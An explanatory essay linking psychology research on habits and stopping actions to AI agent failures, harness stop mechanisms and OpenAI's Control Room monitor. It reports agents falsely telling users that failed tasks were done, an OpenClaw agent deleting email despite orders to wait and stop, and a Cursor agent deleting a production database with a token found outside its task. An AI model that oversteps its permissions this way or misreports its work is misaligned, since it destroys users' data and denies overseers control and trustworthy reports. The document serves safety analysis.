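A habit formed by an hour of key presses is weak compared with one formed by years of nail-biting. Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010) studied long-standing habits in *Can't Control Yourself?* by asking 132 students to carry a diary for one or two weeks. Whenever the students tried to stop themselves doing something, they recorded what it was, how often and where they usually did it, and how they tried to prevent it. Every few days they rated the success of each attempt from 1 to 7.

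One strategy was to think "don't do it" and watch carefully for slips, which Quinn and colleagues call vigilant monitoring. For strong habits, which the students performed almost daily and usually in the same place, monitoring had an average success rating of 3.83, compared with 2.81 for leaving the situation or removing the opportunity. For strong temptations, the ratings were 3.86 and 5.00. Monitoring therefore did about equally well in both cases, although Quinn and colleagues conclude that it suits habits in particular. Leaving or removing the opportunity worked much less well against habits than against temptations, perhaps because people know what tempts them but often don't know what sets off a habit.

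Even monitoring scored only near the middle of the scale and was not reliably better than distraction. The students also chose their own strategies and rated their own success. Quinn and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 65 other students learned to complete word pairs such as "knee–b_n_". To create a strong habit, they made one answer, such as "bend", correct on 75% of the training trials and another answer correct on the other 25%. The students then studied short lists of pairs and had to give the answer from the latest list, even when it was the less familiar one.

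Before the lists, one group was advised to be vigilant and think "don't make mistakes", a second was advised to think "do your best", and a third got no advice. When the list contradicted the more familiar answer, the vigilant group was correct on 71% of trials, the "do your best" group on 60%, and the group without advice on 64%, but vigilance helped only when the habit was strong.

Quinn and colleagues also used the experiment to estimate control and habit separately, as R, the chance that a student deliberately recalls the answer from the list, and H, the chance that habit supplies the answer when recall fails.

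- If the list and the habit agree, the chance of a correct answer is R + (1 − R)H.
- If they disagree, the chance of a habit error is (1 − R)H.

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves R. For strong habits, students were right on 79% of trials when the two agreed and wrong on 38% when they disagreed, so R was 41% and H was about 64%. Across the experiment, R was 50% in the vigilant group and 36% in each of the other groups, while H did not depend on the advice.

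Monitoring therefore seems to hold a habit back without weakening it. Quinn and colleagues doubt that people can keep monitoring themselves for long, and suggest using it to gain time while a better habit forms. One weakness of the experiment is that the advice asked students to be vigilant while they studied the lists, so the vigilant group may have learned the lists better. Their higher R might therefore reflect better preparation rather than a better ability to stop a response already under way.

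### The slips-of-action test

The slips-of-action test, the fruit-picture task that Watson and colleagues used, has no stop signal, so participants must remember which prizes now lose them points. A common score is the percentage of valuable prizes they press for minus the percentage of penalised prizes they press for. A perfect score is 100, and a score of 0 means the change in value made no difference. Some researchers add a control test that marks the pictures themselves as penalised, so participants have to hold back but don't have to think about the prize.

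In the experiment by Watson and colleagues, slips took longer on average than presses for prizes that were still valuable. This, like the slowing before errors in Dodds's second experiment, suggests that some control was operating even when it failed.

Bogdanov, Timmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex*, weakened that control directly. Before the task, they gave one group 40 seconds of magnetic pulses meant to reduce activity in the right inferolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to inhibition. Other groups received pulses meant to increase its activity, pulses meant to have no effect, or no pulses. The first group made about twice as many slips as the others.

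All four groups had learned the task equally well and afterwards remembered the correct responses about equally well, so the extra slips more likely came from weaker control than from poor learning. This supports the idea of a supervisory system that holds habits back. However, each group had only 16 or 17 people, and the pulses meant to increase activity did not reduce slips.

However, the test may not predict everyday slips. In *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018) gave people a coloured cover for their front-door key and a different one for a dummy key on the same ring. After three or six weeks, participants swapped the covers. For the next four days, each time they came home, they recorded whether they had reached for the wrong key, how much time and effort it took to find the right one, and whether they had been thinking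 about the keys.

Mistakes, effort and time all increased after the swap, so the old habit interfered. These difficulties did not correlate significantly with scores on the slips-of-action test (0.12). The analysis included only 38 people, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. However, people who did badly on the test reported a larger increase in attention to their keys. Linnebank and colleagues suggest that the test, with its short training, mainly measures how well people keep their goals in mind, while picking the wrong key depends more on habit strength.

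### Pausing between steps

In all these experiments, the person who has to stop is also the one acting. Their go process continues while the stop process runs, so the stop process has to overtake it. A person who needs longer to decide has to slow down in advance, because they can't pause a key press halfway to think.

Software can be easier to stop. After one tool call finishes, the harness can hold back the next for a second or a week, and the agent does nothing in the meantime. This makes T in the formula as long as necessary, so even a very slow decision to stop can come in time. But the harness has to pause before it sends the next call, because a stop order sent after a delete command is again in a race with that command.

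## Agents that repeat a tool call that no longer works

A harness can pause an agent before every tool call, but the pause helps only if somebody or something recognises that the next call is wrong. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did not recognise its mistake. It scheduled a meeting through a calendar service and put the participants in a field named "attendees", as the service required. The service then renamed the field "guests". When the user asked for another meeting, the agent's context contained the updated tool definition with the new field name, but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

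An agent that had not done the earlier task read the same definition, wrote "guests" and succeeded. The first agent had a routine, although it existed only as one earlier tool call in the conversation.

The error resembles a capture error, because a familiar action replaced a similar one. But the agent wrote the call it had planned, and the plan was out of date, so the error is closer to a mistake than a slip.

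Real services can change what a tool call does without returning an error. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a service replace its tool definitions during a session. Xu and colleagues cite tests in which four of five live interfaces ignored a field they did not recognise and returned no error. The same value can also mean different things in different interfaces. In the task manager Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others.

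### How the experiment worked

Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In some pairs a field or its permitted values changed. For example, one version of the calendar asked for an event's end time and the other for its duration. In other pairs a number kept its range but changed its meaning, so that priority 1 went from highest to lowest, or day 0 from Monday to Sunday. A call in the old form got the same "accepted" reply as a correct one. The agent could always search the current documentation and read back what the service had stored.

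Agents in two groups first completed a task themselves, and a run counted only if the stored result was right. They then got a second task of the same kind in the same conversation. The group with valid experience did both tasks on the same version of the service, while the group with outdated experience had the version switched between tasks. A third group did only the second task. The experiment tested every version change in both directions, so the results do not depend on one version being easier. Six models completed 12,624 runs, and a program checked the stored results.

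In one set of runs, the documentation was incomplete. For instance, it defined priority as a whole number from 1 to 4 without stating whether 1 or 4 was highest. The user supplied the missing information in the first request but not in the second. Agents with valid experience succeeded in 100% of runs, agents without experience in 63%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

The agents without experience had to guess. They succeeded in every run when January was month 1, but in only 40% of runs when it was month 0. The agents with outdated experience always used the old meaning in their first attempt, so they succeeded only when they noticed and corrected the error. This failure is forgivable, because a person who learned on Monday that 4 was the highest priority would probably use 4 on Tuesday too.

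The failures with complete documentation are harder to excuse, because the agents could have found the answer with one search. Agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of change, and agents with valid experience succeeded in every run. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% of runs when only the documentation listed the new fields or values, in 42% when the meaning of a number had changed, and in only 49% even when the tool definition in their context included the new field or value. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent reported the task as done.

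### Why the agents did not check

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first attempt in every run. When the meaning of a number was in question, they did so in 70% of runs. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether that experience was valid or outdated. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed the field "duration_minutes" but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

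The agents were mostly copying their own earlier call. In tests where a field's name or an event's structure changed after the first task, agents completed that task without searching any documentation in 135 of 144 runs. They had no old documentation in context to mislead them, but they still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs.

More experience made the problem worse. With outdated experience, the success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, and the share of runs that included a search fell from 4% to zero. With valid experience, the success rate stayed at 97% or more. An agent's record of reliable work with a tool therefore does little to predict how well it will cope when the tool changes.

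Agents can also carry a routine from one conversation to the next by copying it into their notes. Xu and colleagues tested this with requests that required some memory, such as "invite my review panel". When their experience was outdated, agents succeeded in 47% of runs with the earlier task in the conversation, 72% with a memory file they had written, 76% with entries retrieved from that file, and 61% with a skill they had written. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, which may be why they did better, but the experiment did not test this.

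### Notices, instructions and read-back

Xu and colleagues then tried to make agents with outdated experience notice the change. The table gives the success rate and the average number of model calls per task. For comparison, agents with valid experience averaged 2.9 calls with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete documentation.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
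|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | – |
| Same instruction beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | – |

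The update notice gave the date of the change and referred agents to the documentation. Only 7% of agents searched the documentation before their first attempt. The notice was evidently not enough to make most of them check a call that had worked before.

When the instruction to read the documentation before changing any data was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the beginning of the context), 96% of agents used the old form, compared with 80% of agents that got no instruction. Agents followed the instruction in 98% of first tasks but 4% of second tasks. By the second task they had already read the old version's documentation, and one run reasoned that it could search again but already knew the format. The instruction therefore left agents with more outdated information than they would otherwise have had.

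When the same instruction came at the end of the second request, every agent searched again and 99% succeeded. The instruction was nearly useless when the documentation was incomplete, because the agents searched but did not find the answer. It also added work when nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, raising the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of input text by 40%.

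Read-back means checking the stored result of an action against what the agent intended. Most agents told to do this still wrote the old form first. They then saw that the event had no participants, looked for the cause and corrected it. Read-back works because it tests the outcome, so the agent doesn't have to suspect beforehand that anything has changed. People likewise tend to detect mistakes, as opposed to slips, through the outcome or with outside help.

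The effect of reading back is clearest in agents that do it without instruction. In runs where the tool definition listed the fields or the change was one of meaning, 94 of the 97 agents that used the old form and then read back the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that used it without reading back failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every write and succeeded in every run, while MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5% of runs.

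Read-back is weaker when the documentation is incomplete, because the result shows that a value is wrong but not which value is right. For example, if an agent enters 60 for a one-hour meeting but the service now counts in seconds, the agent reads back a one-minute event and has to work out that it should have entered 3,600. Agents given the read-back instruction succeeded in only 56% of runs in which the unit of time had changed.

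An agent can also see a wrong result and not correct it. When the service returned the stored object after every write, 77 runs still failed, and in 59 of them the agent had received an object that showed the error but did not write again. Returning the object is still an attractive remedy because it adds no calls when the routine is right, and agents with valid experience needed 2.7 calls with it.

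The more serious limit is that read-back happens after the action. An agent can still add the missing guests to a calendar event, but only a check before the call can prevent an email from going to the wrong person.

A developer can also write the check into the routine. Xu and colleagues replaced the record of the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one. When the record included a read-back step, 84% of agents copied the step and 88% succeeded after the change. When it did not, 17% read back and 58% succeeded. Agents fail because they copy earlier steps, but they can also copy a useful check, although this test used a conversation rather than a stored skill.

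These experiments used small artificial services that changed one detail at a time, and the researchers had not preregistered the conditions with incomplete documentation. None of the six models was among the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and all ran in a minimal loop with no built-in verification. A stronger model in a better harness may fail less often.

### When the failure is visible

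The services in *Experience Rot* hid the failure. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested whether agents change course when their calls visibly fail. The idea comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person learns a sorting rule from feedback and the examiner then changes the rule without warning.

Ye asked agents to schedule meetings and gave them three groups of tools for finding a free time. The tools differed only in their names and descriptions, and only one group worked at a time. A call to the other two returned only a failure message. Across 90 requests, the working group could change after the 15th, 40th and 65th. After the 40th and 65th, Ye split each run into branches in which the working group either changed or stayed the same, to compare the same agent with and without a change. Four models each completed 16 such sets of runs.

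The agents soon settled into routines. In about two thirds of the periods after a possible change, mimo-v2.5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite called the same combination of tool groups for every request. deepseek-v4-pro did so in 50% of these periods and gpt-5.5 in 9%.

In one run, deepseek-v4-pro chose the first group at the start and kept calling it after the group that worked had changed twice. It wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then drafted an email proposing a time it had taken from a time-zone tool. It did the same for the next 24 requests, changing only the names and the date. A clearer error message may not help. When Ye replaced the bare failure with a statement that the tool was temporarily unavailable, the scores of gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro hardly changed, though the test had only four or five runs per model.

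The score, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies the share of calls that went to the working group in each period after a possible change:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

An agent that calls the working group and one other group once each for every request makes half its calls to the working group. After two periods it scores only 0.25, even though it may have completed every request. gpt-5.5 did roughly this. It usually tried several groups, so it scored poorly but completed 87% of requests after a change to a group that had never worked before. A better measure of harmful rigidity is the share of requests for which the agent never called the working group.

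Ye also added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions, telling them to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups. The table compares the models with and without this "adaptive" prompt. The last two columns cover periods in which the working group had never worked before.

| Model | Set-shifting accuracy, no prompt | With prompt | Working group never called, no prompt | With prompt |
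|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The rise in gpt-5.5's accuracy is partly due to the advice not to mix groups, since following that advice directly raises the score. The last two columns show a real benefit for gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro, the two models that scored higher on a general index of capability, but the prompt did little for the other two. With only four models, this is weak evidence that capability explains the difference, but a developer can't assume that an instruction that works with one model will work with another.

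The prompt worked when it was in the standing instructions, although the advice to read the documentation had failed there. This is possibly because a failed call reminds the agent of a rule about failures, whereas nothing in the calendar example indicated that the advice applied.

### Checks before a stored routine is reused

Ordinary software can make some checks without relying on the model to follow an instruction. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system that stores a web task as a series of steps. Each step has a purpose, a written procedure, sometimes code, and two gates. A gate tests something the program can observe, such as whether the page is in the expected state.

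1. The first gate tests whether the conditions for the step hold. If they don't, the agent tries to repair the situation.
2. The system runs the stored code.
3. The second gate tests the result.
4. If the code fails its gates, the agent follows the written procedure instead. If that fails too, the agent works from the purpose alone.

The system abandons only the step that no longer fits and keeps the rest of the routine. To test it, El Hattami and colleagues let agents build up routines on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and then apply them unchanged to version 18. Agents with the old routines completed 111 of 180 tasks, and agents that started fresh on version 18 completed 110. Two other systems, which give the model its past experience as text, did worse with old experience than with none. One completed 62 tasks instead of 88, and the other completed 70 instead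 of 90.

These systems differ in more than their gates, so the gates alone may not explain the results. A separate test removed only the gates and used 258 difficult tasks without a version change. Success fell from 38.4% to 32.6%, and the rate at which updates to stored routines broke something that had worked rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. Gates therefore help, but nobody measured how much they contributed to surviving the GitLab upgrade.

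A gate also detects only the errors it tests for. If the second gate had checked only whether the calendar service replied "accepted", the event without participants would have passed. Norman's driver who kept saying "window" made the same kind of incomplete check.

Facts in an agent's memory are harder to check than web pages, because no tool definition changes when a user's life does. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second remark never says that the first is out of date. They wrote 400 scenarios of this kind and asked three types of question about each:

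- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day;
- an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a plan for this week's commute.

The best model tested, Gemini-3.1-pro from February 2026, was right 55.2% of the time overall. On indirect conflicts like the broken leg, it answered 69% of direct questions correctly, but only 14% of requests that assumed the old fact and 55% of ordinary requests. An agent may therefore answer correctly when a monitor asks whether its memory is current, yet still act on the old memory.

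Retrieving the new fact did not solve the problem either. In one memory system, searches for the requests that assumed the old fact found the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. Chao and colleagues had more success with a system that, when new information arrives, looks for older memories it might affect and marks them as outdated before anyone asks about them. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, this raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests, the system still scored only 32% for direct conflicts and 43% for indirect ones.

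*PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory can still be highly relevant to a request, so a search by relevance will continue to find it. The paper recommends keeping such memories as a historical record but preventing the agent from basing decisions on them.

A routine can be wrong for a task even when nothing has changed. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, refined a skill for handling PDF files separately for project managers and data scientists. Each version improved results in its own role, by 11.7 and 6.2 percentage points, but using one role's version for the other lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Jiang and colleagues also found that incompatible contexts are one reason skills fail. A check before reuse should therefore test whether the routine suits the current task as well as whether it still runs.

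### The Einstellung effect

Both *Experience Rot* and the set-shifting test refer to the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved problems with one method keep using it when a better one is available. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with imaginary water jugs. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* gives a typical problem, measuring out 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

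After several such problems, Luchins set some that also had a shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3, for instance, a person can get 20 units by the long method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) or by taking 3 from 23. Most people kept using the long method. When he then set a problem that only the short method could solve, many said it was impossible.

The effect grows with practice, as it did in the agents. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Among students without practice, 76% used the short method on both of the next two problems, compared with 22% after one practice problem and 7% after 40. On the problem that only the short method could solve, success fell from 95% without practice to 43% after 40. This is a clearer effect of practice than researchers have usually found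 in tests of habit.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found a possible explanation by tracking the eyes of expert chess players. The players quickly saw a familiar way to win and said they were looking for a better one, but kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar solution. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a review by Bilalić and colleagues, describes a related experiment in which the familiar checkmate took five moves and a better one took three. Only half the International Masters found the three-move checkmate, and none of the Candidate Masters, who rank two levels lower, did. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, every player found the three-move checkmate.

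The agent that wrote "attendees" when "guests" was in its context also failed to use available information. But Xu and colleagues claim only that the behaviour is similar, not that the mechanism is shared. Their caution is justified because people and agents respond differently to failure and to advice.

People can often give up a familiar method when it is plainly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Some agents in the set-shifting test, however, kept calling tools that had just failed. But more than half of the students with 40 practice problems also failed when the old method stopped working.

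A single sentence beside the request raised the agents' success from 46% to 99%. People rarely override strong habits so completely. In the experiment by Quinn and colleagues, advice to be vigilant raised students' accuracy only to 71%, and Dodds's participants still pressed the wrong key on some trials after a warning. However, the Einstellung effect forms within minutes and may be easier to break than a long-standing habit. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of Luchins's subjects found the shorter solution when he told them "Don't be blind."

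A better test is whether the old method still interferes after a person or an agent has given it up. It does in people. Chess experts who had first seen the position with the familiar checkmate took 78 seconds to find the shorter one after the familiar one was gone, while similar players who had never seen it took 37 seconds. The agents showed almost no such delay. When Xu and colleagues put the current documentation beside the request, agents with outdated experience succeeded 99% of the time and needed 2.9 model calls, the same number as agents with valid experience.

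## Two deletions that were not stopped in time: an inbox and a company database

Reading back the result of a deletion may come too late to correct anything. In 2026 one agent deleted email for several minutes while its user ordered it to stop, and another deleted a company's database with a single request in about nine seconds. A better way to give the stop order would have saved some of the email, but no order could realistically have come in time to save the database.

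### The inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was running it on a Mac mini and messaging it from her phone. Yue wrote in a post, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), that she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

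The agent began deleting anyway. A comment in one of its commands read "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

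Yue then ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). She ended the running programs on the computer itself, which works whether or not the model responds to instructions. How much email she lost is unclear. IBTimes UK reports thousands of messages, while the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, reports hundreds.

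The agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again. That promise is only text in the conversation, so it cannot affect what the agent does in a later session unless the harness saves it and puts it back into the context.

### How the instruction disappeared

Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces a long context with a shorter version. She had used the same workflow for weeks on a "toy inbox" without trouble. Every email an agent reads takes up space in its context, and her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. The shorter version left out the instruction to wait for her approval.

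The screenshot shows the agent's commands but not its shortened context, so this explanation rests on Yue's account. It fits what the agent did, since an agent that kept the goal of clearing out old mail but lost the condition attached to it would reasonably start deleting. The error was therefore a mistake rather than a slip, and a monitor that compared the agent's commands with its plan would have missed it.

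People also forget what they meant to do, but someone who walks into a room and forgets why usually knows that something is missing, and may remember after going back. An agent has no such feeling when an instruction is lost in compaction, because the remaining context can look exactly as it would if the instruction had never been given.

Testing on the toy inbox could not have exposed the problem, because the failure depended on the amount of mail. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success had made her overconfident. The agents in *Experience Rot* also checked less after more successes, so the user and the agent could have shared this weakness here.

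A developer could protect such an instruction by having the harness copy it word for word into the context after every compaction. But the model might still not follow it, since most agents in the calendar experiments stopped following a standing instruction after the first task. Denying the agent permission to delete mail would be safer. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access to the mail.

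### What happens to a message sent to a busy agent

The model may not have received Yue's commands, although the OECD summary describes the agent as ignoring them. An older version of the documentation, preserved in a modified copy of OpenClaw called openskynet, lists "collect" as the default setting for messages to a busy agent. Under this setting, the harness holds new messages until the current run ends and then gives them to the model together. If Yue had that setting, the harness was holding her orders to stop until the deletion finished.

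OpenClaw already had a way to stop a run without involving the model. The harness aborted the run if the user sent "/stop" or a message consisting only of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt", as the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows. None of Yue's three orders was on this list. "STOP OPENCLAW" therefore went to the model as an ordinary message, though "stop" alone would probably have worked.

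The developers extended the list almost immediately. In version 2026.2.24-beta.1, numbered for the day after Yue's post, they added "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and stop words in other languages, and began to accept punctuation after a phrase, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not name the incident. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's orders would abort a run today.

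The message still has to match a phrase exactly. The list does not include "stop deleting my emails", so the harness would treat that as ordinary text. Exact matching presumably prevents a request such as "stop the newsletter from going out on Friday" from aborting the agent, but a frightened user has to guess the right words. OpenClaw's own control screen has a Stop button, which avoids the guessing, but Yue was writing from a chat app on her phone.

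A message that matches no stop phrase now goes through a different queue. OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists four settings:

- "steer", now the default, gives the message to the model during the current run;
- "followup" saves each message for a separate turn after the run;
- "collect" saves the messages and combines them where it can;
- "interrupt" aborts the run and starts on the newest message.

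Steering sounds immediate, but it has to wait for the agent loop. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes the order of events in the built-in version.

1. The model asks for one or more tool calls.
2. The harness starts the first call without checking whether the user has sent anything new.
3. That call normally runs to its end.
4. If the calls run one after another, the harness now checks for messages. If one is waiting, it skips the remaining calls and records that they did not run. If the calls run in parallel, it skips none of them.
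5. The harness adds the user's message after the results and queries the model again.

Suppose the model has just issued a command that deletes 500 emails, and the user writes "leave those alone" before the command runs. The harness runs it anyway, because it doesn't check for new messages before the first tool call. The control screen has a "Send now" link that can interrupt some running tools, but not all. A message shown as sent in the chat may not have reached the model yet.

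OpenClaw therefore warns that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". A recognised stop command takes a separate path and reports what it cancelled. When a user stops a whole session, the harness cancels the waiting messages before the active run, because otherwise a waiting message could start new work as soon as the run ended.

This path doesn't cover commands that an agent starts in the background and leaves running while it does something else. To end such a command, OpenClaw advises the user to ask the agent to kill it, which makes the stop depend on the model again. Ending every process on the host, as Yue did, is cruder but doesn't depend on the model.

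An order to stop that the model must read can fail because it is stuck in a queue, because compaction removes it, or because the model reads it and continues. PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts an example of the last failure from December 2025, when a user of the programming agent Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. An order that the harness enforces avoids these failures, but the harness can have bugs. In the same case, a member of the Cursor team admitted to a critical bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, a setting that should have limited the agent to reading. Developers therefore have to test the stop path like any other part of the program, including while the agent is busy.

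### The database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. A Cursor agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. The most detailed account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written a little over 30 hours after the deletion.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before customers see them. It found that a credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

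PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. But Railway did not limit tokens to a purpose, so the same token could delete any volume, which Crane had not known. The agent sent one request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside it, so they were deleted too.

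Later reports changed some of these details. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) calls Cursor a product operated by Anthropic, but in Crane's account Anthropic supplied only the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor was another vendor's tool. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* says the access came through Railway's interface for AI agents, but the command Crane printed went to Railway's general programming interface. Crane says both interfaces use the same permissions.

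Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. That caution is justified because the agent wrote its explanation afterwards, in reply to an accusation, and a model can produce a plausible account that does not match what led to the action. Anything the agent wrote before sending the deletion request would be better evidence, like Potter's shout before she fired.

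If the explanation is right, the agent made two errors. Nobody had asked it to delete a volume, so its plan was a mistake. It also specified its target too loosely and deleted production data when it meant to affect only staging, which resembles Norman's description error. A monitor that compared the request with the plan might have detected the wrong target, but only if it had information about which data the volume contained.

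The agent's instructions did prohibit "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. A literal reader could conclude that the rule did not apply, though its purpose was obvious. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the services an agent calls must enforce the limits.

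### What PocketOS got back

Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

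Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, and Mallett reports that PocketOS had its data back two days after the deletion. The customers had to get through a weekend without knowing that the data could be recovered. A backup is much more useful if its owner knows in advance that it exists and how long restoring from it takes.

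Restoring an older version of the database also caused damage. The payment company Stripe kept billing customers who had signed up during the missing three months, but the restored database had no accounts for them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile Stripe's records with the database. Restoring one system does not undo what others have done in the meantime, so an agent's actions across several services are harder to reverse than edits to files in a folder.

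### The race at an agent's speed

In the race model, a stop succeeds only if d + s is less than T. For an agent, d is mostly the time until somebody notices, s is the time until the harness or the outside software halts the work, and T is the time the action takes.

At PocketOS, T was at most nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick for a person but up to 67 times too slow. Making s zero would not have changed the outcome. Even halting the agent within the nine seconds might not have helped, because Railway was carrying out the deletion itself once it had accepted the request.

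A deletion of many separate items is different. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's claim, in a since-deleted Reddit post of September 2026, that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. That is an average of 468 files a second. If the rate was constant, the number of files lost before a stop takes effect would be

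files lost = 468 × (d + s), up to 48,218

A user who decides to stop the agent and takes seven seconds to find the right window and press a key loses about 3,300 files in that time. If the user first took 30 seconds to notice the deletion, about 14,000 more files would be lost. Even this slow stop would save more than 30,000 files, because each file has its own point of no return, whereas PocketOS had one for the whole database.

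Of the three users, Yue had the best chance of stopping her agent. It worked through the inbox one command at a time, and the harness could have stopped it between any two commands. According to the time stamps, she sent her last order two to four minutes after her first message, and she then still had to get to the computer. She spent most of that time on orders that had no effect. An order that the harness recognised would have cut s from minutes to the time the current command took to finish.

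In the stop-signal experiments, people's process for stopping an action was roughly as fast as the action itself. An agent's user has to watch a screen, understand what is happening and tell the agent to stop, while the agent acts at computer speed. The comparison fails on timing, so it is unwise to rely on a person to interrupt an agent's quickest actions.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

An automatic system can respond faster than a user. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research jobs, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

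凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works. A monitoring model reads the working model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. Each time a job requests more output from its model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because this check uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

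The system also fails closed, meaning that if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again. OpenClaw's chat commands have the opposite default, so an agent continues unless it receives a stop order it recognises. Failing closed is safer, but a fault in the control system interrupts every job that depends on it. A research laboratory can accept these interruptions more easily than a business whose customers are waiting for an agent.

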